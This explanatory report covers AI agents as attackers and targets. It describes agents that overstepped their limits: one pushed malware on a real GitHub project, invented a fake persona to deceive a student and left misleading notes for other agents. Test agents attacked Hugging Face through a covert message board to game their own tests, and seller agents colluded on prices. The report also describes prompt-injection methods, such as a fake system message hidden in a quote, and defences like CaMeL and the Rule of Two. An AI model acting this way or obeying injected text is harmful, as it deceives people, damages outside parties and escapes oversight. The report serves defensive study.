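The victim can limit the loss by setting a minimum amount to receive. If the victim requires at least 9 B, the attacker can put in no more than about 0.53 A beforehand, and gains about 0.11 A. But a tight minimum also makes the trade fail whenever the price moves slightly for innocent reasons. The minimum is part of the public trade, so the attacker can calculate exactly how bad a price the victim will accept, much as a seller's agent can once it has heard the buyer's budget.

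The attacker tells no lies and breaks no rule of the pool, but it offers the victim nothing. It raises the price, lets the victim pay it and takes the difference. No owner who saw this coming would go ahead with the trade, so the case for calling it hard bargaining is weak, even though the victim agreed to any price down to the minimum. Agents built on language models can be exploited in the same way when their reactions are this easy to predict. A cruder version is to make a quick, bad offer to an agent that accepts the first offer it gets.

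### Extortion in repeated games

Agents that deal with each other many times can also use their future behaviour as a threat. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that do this with mathematical precision. The strategies apply to repeated games in which cooperation gives the players their highest combined score, but each can gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick used one such game to study pseudonyms that are easy to replace. In their game, two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a lone cheat gets 2 points while the other player loses 1.

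An extortioner can force the following relation between the average payoffs, whatever the other player does:

*s*₁ − *P* = *χ*(*s*₂ − *P*)

Here *s*₁ is the extortioner's average payoff per round, *s*₂ is the target's, and *P* is what each gets when both cheat. The extortioner chooses the factor *χ*, which is greater than 1. With *P* = 0 and *χ* = 3, the extortioner always gets three times as much as the target.

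In this game, the extortioner can achieve that by looking only at the previous round. It cooperates 80% of the time if both cooperated, 50% if only the target did, 30% if only the extortioner did, and never if both cheated. Against a target that always cooperates, it cheats in two of every seven rounds, averaging about 1.29 points per round to the target's 0.43. If the target instead cooperates at random half the time, the averages fall to about 0.64 and 0.21. The target does best by always cooperating, but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner.

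An agent that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will therefore learn to give in. The target can instead refuse to cooperate. Both players then get zero, and the extortioner loses three times as much as the target. Refusing is worthwhile if the extortioner can learn from it or if future partners are watching. The target can also use the same strategy, but two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero (*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, 2012). In a real market, the target can often trade with someone else, which the game does not allow.

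Extortion does poorly when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners increasingly meet each other. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Generous strategies, which forgive some cheating, do better in all but the smallest populations, according to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

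Extortioners may do better in markets than these results suggest. Their prospects improve considerably if the two players come from separate populations, as buyers and sellers do. They can also last if they recognise each other and exploit only outsiders, which agents with verifiable identities could presumably do. This danger is so far theoretical for language-model agents. In a repeated game of the same type at Anthropic, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and then all cheated at once, which hurt them all.

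### Sellers that fix prices

Agents can also harm buyers by cooperating with each other instead of competing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight sellers' agents offered goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. Economic theory predicts that such sellers will undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. If the wholesale price is 10 and the sellers agree on a minimum of 14, buyers pay at least 4 more per item than under full competition, even though no single seller deceives them and each agent is doing what its owner asked.

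Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because full competition would also lead to equal prices, though close to cost. A price that stayed well above the cost of 10 would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the price level. Tacit collusion is still plausible, because a seller gains little by cutting its price if it knows its rivals will match the cut within a round, and agents built on the same model can easily predict that response.

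Closing the private channel would therefore stop the explicit agreements but perhaps not the high prices. Hiding the board might work better against sellers, but buyers need it to compare offers. A buyer's agent that checked every listing would find the same price everywhere and could reasonably mistake it for the market price.

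## Attacks on people and outside organisations

Agents have attacked people and organisations that never chose to deal with them, such as a volunteer who maintains free software or a company whose servers an agent found online. These targets have not agreed on any rules with the attacker. There may be no shared platform to complain to, and a platform that can remove an agent's account may still not know who runs the agent. Even the owner may not know what the agent has done. For example, agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

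Most of the well-documented cases were accidental and happened during safety tests. Deliberate attacks are harder to study because criminals don't publish logs of what their agents did. The remedy depends on whether one agent acted alone, several worked together, or people directed them.

### A student, a maintainer and an agent under test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks to measure how well agents can hack. An agent typically has to find a protected piece of data in the network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the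 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had failed to solve its task inside the simulated network. It noticed that one machine there contacted GitHub, and it searched the site for the software it thought the machine was downloading. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the project it picked belonged to developers with no link to the test. The agent sent them a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that contained hidden malware.

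Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the malware and posted a public warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, reports that the agent denied the accusation from its first account. It then opened a second account in the name of an engineer in Germany and used it to say that the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He checked the code with Claude, a chatbot from Anthropic, the same company the agent came from, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

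This was a Sybil attack with only two accounts. In its reasoning, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first account's denial, so that it would look like independent feedback (summarised in AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, 2026). The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". The agent also emailed both project maintainers under invented names and left a message for other AI agents falsely saying that the change already had approval.

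AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but thought that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. One outsider who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. If the person had used an ordinary computer, the agent might have reached their own files.

The agents also helped each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used these, although AISI had meant the runs to be independent.

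The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live.

The test conditions explain part of what happened. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to stay away from real systems or to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, though some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents attacked real targets in these conditions. His view is reasonable for the hacking, which was the agents' task. The missing network controls also made the deception possible,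 but they don't explain why an agent would invent a German engineer to discredit a student.

The rate of 9 runs in 43 therefore applies to one model on hacking tasks with its safeguards off. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the model many times from chosen points in the July transcript, in some cases after changing what the model would read there. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results:

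| Point in the transcript | What the model read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | The original text | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | A warning in its own notes that real people could come to harm | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | The original text | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

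A warning thus made a large difference before the attack but hardly any once it was under way, an effect Anthropic calls "momentum". The model kept notes on its progress and later took them as proof that the plan was sound. In its reasoning, it sometimes treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while describing other people in the same conversation as real. AISI similarly found that when the model was asked whether going ahead would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then went ahead.

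These results make it unlikely that the agent simply mistook real people for simulated ones and would have stopped if corrected. But they come from variations on a single transcript, and the researchers added the explicit evidence in the replays, so the results don't show what the agent had worked out in July. Not all models behave this way. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point. However, AISI found that other models carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

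Anthropic (2026) examined four earlier accidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Both attacks succeeded, unlike the one on the GitHub project.

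In July, Anthropic described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It now considers that description a mistake. When it showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model mid-task seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

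Anthropic's other findings suggest that the right information can still stop some agents. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 stopped in the PyPI case only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped by itself in the original run after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most replays, so the original result may have been luck.

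In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this to real targets. But that isn't very reassuring, given how Mythos 5 used the same claim.

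### An attack on a developer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, which replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent was working in public for a private owner, not taking part in a safety test.

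The project required a person to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than making the change himself would have taken. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post instead of to the full discussion. He concludes that the attack was effective, but his estimate is informal, and comments siding with the agent don't show lasting damage to his career. The attack also failed to get the code accepted, since the project later decided that the improvement wasn't worth the trouble.

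The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that a different AI tool had fabricated them. Nobody had intended to harm him this time, but anyone who searched for his name could have found a respected source misquoting him.

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had no known operator at first. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything it did.

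In a later post, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack.

The agent's persona file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The file contained no order to attack anyone and no trick for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had been added.

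Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the post, and 5% that a person pretended to be an agent. The agent's code request, attack and apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it wrote its long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator cannot be verified, could have invented the persona file, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. The only independent record is what the agent did on GitHub. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but in the introduction to his posts he states as fact that the agent acted autonomously, which he cannot know.

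Shambaugh argues that the answer makes little difference, because in either case anyone can now produce personal attacks easily and anonymously. That is true for victims, but the answer matters a good deal for prevention, since better default persona files and closer supervision could help a careless owner but would not stop a malicious one. He also warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. This forecast is based on one case and assumes that the attacks would remain persuasive when there are thousands of them.

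### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and each was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

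OpenAI had switched off safeguards for these tests. The agents improvised the board by leaving messages for each other in the names of files on an internal system they had broken into, as Anderson describes. OpenAI cleared the first board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. They seem to have looked for other agents mainly when they were stuck, and they used methods of attack that others had posted. By late August there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop what was happening.

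Anderson writes that the agents wanted the answers to their tests, but METR thought that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked and that stealing answer keys was secondary. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on their own tests, not out of hostility to the company. In that respect they resemble the agent that tried to plant malware on GitHub.

OpenAI believes its training made the agents more willing to go along with each other. It trains models to work under a coordinating agent, and they may have learned to defer to other agents in general. If so, the same habit could appear in ordinary products that use teams of agents. But Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents also cooperated without permission in the AISI tests, and that nobody outside the company has confirmed how it trains them.

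### Can a group do more than its members?

The number of agents in an attack can be misleading, because 700 agents might achieve no more together than they would separately. Anthropic compared the two arrangements by having agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task with a legitimate use.

Anthropic gave each of 45 agents a virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the same projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

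The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3.2, but these figures don't cover the same code. The independent agents had to keep to the core parts, while the group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core, the group found about 5 per million tokens. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure. The group is still slightly ahead in this rough calculation, even though it spent some of its tokens outside the core, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so the difference may not mean much.

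Much of the group's advantage thus came from being free to choose where to look, and Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom. Cooperation may have helped the group to choose well, because its members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary, because they found only 12 of the same flaws. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, and the independent agents missed 254 of the group's.

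Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated groups of agents will eventually do much better than independent searches, but its own results are less encouraging on tasks where agents depend on each other's work. It asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and the games were bad with every model. With the older models, the share of code changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this drop mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted.

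Anderson suspects groups of agents have a greater advantage in real attacks than in a bug search. Many agents working at once can do more before the defenders react, and one agent may learn what to look for from another's discovery. He thinks the agents might have failed to break into Hugging Face without the methods they got from the message board. This is plausible, but nobody has rerun the attack without the board. The bug search supports the more modest conclusion that an attacker with four times as many tokens can expect to find more flaws, whether or not the agents talk to each other.

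### Agents under human direction

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by the hacking group GTG-1002, in which people directed AI agents. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the attack when the group split it into harmless-looking tasks.

The GTG-1002 campaign was deliberate hostile use, unlike the accidents at OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards before their agents attacked anyone, so the accidents are weak evidence of how well those safeguards work. GTG-1002 had to get around Anthropic's safeguards, and did. The campaign also did not depend on the agents judging their goals badly, since people supplied the goal and hid it from them. Training agents to stay within the scope of a task would have helped in the AISI tests, but a group like GTG-1002 needs agents that conscientiously complete small, innocent-looking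 tasks.

With Claude Fable, Anthropic has since introduced stricter filters meant to block all requests in the most dangerous fields. Anderson expects attackers may still be able to split up tasks in other fields. He is more worried about open-weight models, where the main protection is the model's own refusals.

AISI said in August that it had seen no clear sign, outside testing, of agents going beyond their instructions as its own had. The GTG-1002 campaign doesn't contradict this, because the agents in it were following instructions. But a lack of reports is only weak evidence that this isn't happening, since victims may not realise that an agent attacked them. Demir thought the agent was a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

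### Persuasion and false crowds

The agent on GitHub failed to persuade the maintainer, but current systems can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is stronger evidence, because it is easier to agree with someone in a survey than to give money away.

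The study measured these effects on its participants. A hostile agent has to get people's attention first, and someone like Demir may publicly contradict it. The study therefore shows what such a system can achieve once people are listening, but not how many people a real campaign would win over.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines many false personas acting together. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text repeatedly, which made them fairly easy to find. Language-model agents can each write differently, join a community, respond to its members and coordinate with each other. People partly judge what is normal or acceptable by what others seem to think, so on this argument a swarm could create a false impression of consensus even if no single message is especially convincing.

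Each step is believable, but the article is a forecast and does not measure how such a swarm would affect an election. The persuasion study does not fill this gap, because its results cannot be multiplied by the number of personas. Ten accounts making the same case may be hardly more convincing than two, or may make readers suspicious. A better test would show people the same arguments from one persona and from many, and check their views again some weeks later.

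The GitHub exchange is a very small example of what the article describes. Two accounts that agreed with each other were enough to make a student doubt a correct finding. He could settle the matter by rechecking the code, and the maintainer could refuse the change. But someone who wants to know what their neighbours think about a new law has no file to inspect, and would have to ask people they know are real.

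## How a single agent can be protected

An owner who lets an assistant deal with strangers has to expect some of them to be hostile. Several defences can limit the damage, but each has a different weakness.

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and calendar and make payments. The owner asks it to book a boiler service for next week and spend at most $180. It finds a company it has never dealt with, whose agent quotes $180. That agent also seeks an extra $60 and the owner's calendar for the next two months, which would show when the house is empty. It has no right to either.

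A hostile company's agent can try to get a user's calendar and money from their assistant in two ways. It can hide a command in its quote, such as a fake system message telling the assistant to export the calendar and pay a "registration fee". Or it can ask politely, claiming that it needs the calendar to find a convenient time and $60 to reserve a part. Checking the company's identity would help hold it responsible later, but wouldn't show whether either request is honest.

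### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can train a model to resist malicious instructions by putting them in the emails, web pages and tool results of practice tasks, and rewarding the model for finishing the owner's task without following them. Some also train the model to prioritise instructions from the developer and owner over text from third parties, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

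Models became considerably better at resisting attacks in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan built the test with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, so their scores mostly reflect training.

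In the boiler example, such a model would probably ignore the hidden command. The polite request is harder to defend against, because it contains nothing that looks like an injected instruction and the assistant has to share some free times anyway. In the *ConVerse* travel tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at refusing harmful actions than at keeping data private.

### Filters on either side of the model

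A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text or actions. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some of its products also have an "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. The probes might catch the fake system message in the boiler company's quote. If they miss it, the classifier can still stop the agent from sending the calendar out.

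Anthropic tested both arrangements. The figures show the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting:

| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.31% | 0.09% |

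Auto mode helped most where the model alone was weak. Probes alone helped less, and barely helped Mythos 5. Almost no coding attacks succeeded against that model, but nearly a third of browser attacks did, so a good score in one setting is a poor guide to another. Neither setting closely resembles a negotiation, such as one over a boiler.

No attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, but if about 1% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of that size would have a fair chance of including none of them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently, because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. But the layers could still share a weakness. For example, an attacker's request for $60 to reserve a part looks harmless as a message, and the resulting payment looks ordinary.

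Filters can also stop an agent from completing its task when they block something harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so more than 90% of the flagged messages would be harmless. Anthropic's browser results count only attacks, so they don't show how much legitimate work auto mode prevents.

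Narrower filters can preserve more of an agent's usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. This prevents an attacker from getting the agent to load a made-up address containing its owner's data, while most ordinary links still work.

### Attackers who can practise

Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These defences relied on training, warnings in the prompt or some form of detection, so the result provides little evidence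 about designs that limit what a fooled model can do.

Persistence alone also helps an attacker. VentureBeat gives February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded in 17.8% of cases. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The boiler company's agent can try again in every message and use what it learned from one customer's assistant against the next.

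The tests behind the table allow for adaptation, but to different degrees. In coding, the attacking program had practised on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, but against earlier models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better than 0.56%. But Anthropic considers its tests favourable to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face and repeated failures may get them detected.

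The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the zeros in the browser test as a sign that the problem may be over, at least in Anthropic's own software, but also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Part of the improvement came from better filters. When Anthropic tested the older Opus 4.5 in a browser, its original safeguards lowered the attacks' success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the history of the 12 defences is a good reason to wait for outsiders to attack it.

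### Keeping commands apart from data

Training and filters both try to make a model recognise an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is meant to keep the owner safe even when the model fails to recognise one. It uses two models. One sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no tools. For the boiler, the program might look like this:

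```
reply = ask(company, "boiler service next week")
price = extract(reply, "price", number)
slot  = extract(reply, "appointment", date_and_time)
if price <= 180 and is_free(calendar, slot):
    book(company, slot)
    pay(company, price)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and applies the same label to anything the program calculates from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending calendar entries to anyone outside the household, and another might require the recipient of a payment to come from the owner's request or an approved list.

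The hidden command can now do very little. The model that reads it can't export a calendar, and the model that wrote the program never receives it. The program also has no line that pays a registration fee, so no wording in the quote can cause such a payment. The Frontier Model Forum calls such guarantees deterministic, because they come from the interpreter's rules rather than a model's judgement about what looks suspicious.

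The company still controls the values it supplies. If it would normally charge $120, it can ask for $180, and the program will pay. It can also learn a little about the calendar by proposing different times and seeing which ones the assistant accepts. Preventing that would require a limit on the number of proposals, or a rule that private data can't affect whether a message is sent.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests with simulated email, banking and travel services, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a small loss for tasks whose steps are known in advance, but CaMeL is less suited to negotiation. If the company asks which model of boiler the owner has, the program has no step for answering, so the assistant has to go back to its owner or write a new program. If it lets the company's message determine the new program, it loses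 the protection. The defence also depends on someone writing rules that are strict enough.

### A restricted language between agents

Agents can keep talking more freely if something translates between them, as Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*. Their firewall lets through only certain kinds of messages and personal data, just as a network firewall lets through only certain kinds of traffic.

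One firewall turns whatever the outside agent writes into a closed language that the developer controls, with a fixed set of fields and permitted values. The company's paragraph about convenient times and reserved parts might become:

```
request: appointment_times
price: 180
extra_fee: 60
fee_reason: parts
```

The assistant never sees the original wording, so a fake system message cannot reach it. Flattery and false deadlines are also removed. CaMeL's program would ignore these too, but an ordinary assistant might be influenced by them.

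Another firewall removes detail from the owner's data before the assistant receives it. "Oncology appointment, 10:00 to 11:30" becomes "busy", and two months of calendar become three free slots next week. The assistant can't be talked into revealing the details of the appointment because it never had them. The firewalls take their rules from earlier conversations on the same kind of task, including ones where something went wrong. In simulated travel planning, the firewalls substantially reduced both leaks and manipulation, and the agents could still adapt their plans.

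The firewall lets the extra $60 through, labelled as a fee for parts, because it can establish that the company wants the fee but not whether the boiler needs parts. A company that receives the owner's free slots every week could also work out when the owner tends to be home.

A closed language can carry only the kinds of information it was designed for. For example, a format built for prices and times would drop a warning from the company's agent that the manufacturer has recalled this boiler and the owner should turn it off. Developers can add a field for safety notices, but each new field gives a hostile agent another way to mislead. A free-text field would bring back most of the risk that the closed language was meant to remove.

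### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Another defence leaves the conversation alone and limits what the assistant can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its present task needs. For the boiler, the assistant can see when the owner is free but not why, cannot read old email, and has a single-use card with a $180 limit. Even if the company's agent completely persuades the assistant, it still cannot get the $60.

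A limit like this doesn't help if the company takes the $180 and never sends anyone, and it blocks an honest company that needs a $60 part. Some products let users grant access for one task or one occasion, or run the agent logged out of their accounts. The Frontier Model Forum points out that withdrawing access after every task makes an assistant less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from each day's email.

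Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a simple check. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all of these properties, the agent should have human supervision or another reliable check. The properties resemble Willison's lethal trifecta, but the last is broader because it covers payments and deletions as well as sending data out.

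The boiler task needs all three properties, but the owner's software could split it between two sessions. One talks to the company and knows only the price limit and three free times. The other has the calendar and the payment card but never reads the company's messages. It receives just a price and a time, and checks both before paying. This is much safer than one session that does everything. The price and time still come from a stranger, though, so someone has to decide that a number is harmless enough not to count as untrusted input. The session that talks to the company could also be hijacked and, even without private data, send abuse or malicious messages to other people.

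Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous when a single agent combines them. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact listed in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds a file, exports it and sends it. The system allows each step, but together the steps send an internal report outside the company.

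To find such cases, the researchers mapped which of 914 tools in 30 simulated services could make another tool usable, then worked backwards from a harmful result. For each model, they built 250 scenarios in which the user's request was harmless and the agent could have completed it safely. Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 7.6% of its scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 18.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.6% and GLM-5.2 in 31.6%.

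These rates come from scenarios designed to go wrong, so they don't indicate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Opus 4.8 also designed the scenarios and simulated the services, which may have affected its own low score. But the study suggests that an owner should consider how many services are connected to an assistant as well as the permissions on each, since a task like the boiler booking doesn't need the other 29 services.

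### Quarantined memory

All these limits can expire when the session ends, while a false memory remains. Suppose the company's agent mentions at the end of the conversation that it now bills annual services automatically. If the assistant saves this as a fact, next year's invoice may look like something the owner already agreed to.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming OpenClaw* that a planted memory can also stop an assistant from helping its own user. They got a made-up rule into an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent cited it to refuse a harmless request from its user. They recommend checking the integrity of memories, as one of several defences at different stages of an agent's work.

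A quarantine keeps text from outsiders in a separate store, with its source and date. The assistant can consult this text when dealing with the same company again, but doesn't load it into other tasks or treat it as an instruction. An entry moves into ordinary memory only after the owner confirms it or a reliable source supports it. The line about automatic billing would stay in the company's file, labelled "claimed by the boiler company, 4 March".

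The quarantine label has to survive when an agent summarises its logs, which agents regularly do to save space. A summary that says "boiler service renews automatically" no longer shows that the claim came from quarantined text. The software therefore has to mark anything the agent derives from quarantined text as quarantined too, much as CaMeL's interpreter does with values. Over time, a growing share of the assistant's memory will carry the mark, because most of its work is reading what other people wrote. A strict quarantine would then make it lose useful information, such as the engineer's remark that a valve will need replacing next winter, while a loose one would let through both that remark and the billing claim.

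### Asking the owner

The assistant could ask its owner about the $60. A person who knows that the boiler worked last week may spot the trick at once, and no filter has that information. Approval is most useful for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. The request should show what will actually happen, for example "pay $60 to a company you have never used, in addition to the agreed $180", instead of the assistant's description, which the company may have influenced.

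Approval works less well the more often the owner has to give it. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is malicious, the owner will approve harmless requests for about a hundred days before seeing a malicious one. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval may provide only an illusion of oversight when users click through requests, and that checking each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

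Asking the owner to approve fewer actions helps, but someone has to choose which actions can go ahead without approval. If the agent asks only about payments over $50, the owner would see the $60 fee, but not if the company split it into two payments of $30. Applying the limit to the total for the whole task avoids this. Privacy is harder to protect in this way because a leak has no obvious size, and an owner asked to "share availability with the company" may not realise that this means sharing two months of appointments.

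### When the guard becomes the target

Owners tired of approving every action can have a second agent do it, or have that agent inspect a stranger's files before the main agent uses them. The second agent has to read any hostile material to judge it, so an attacker can target that agent too.

*Double Agents* (AI Now Institute, July 2026) describes "Friendly Fire", an attack by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf. They asked coding agents to review the security of software from an untrusted source. Text in that software led the agents to run malicious code on the machines they were supposed to protect. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes where the agent approves its own commands, according to ITPro. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5.

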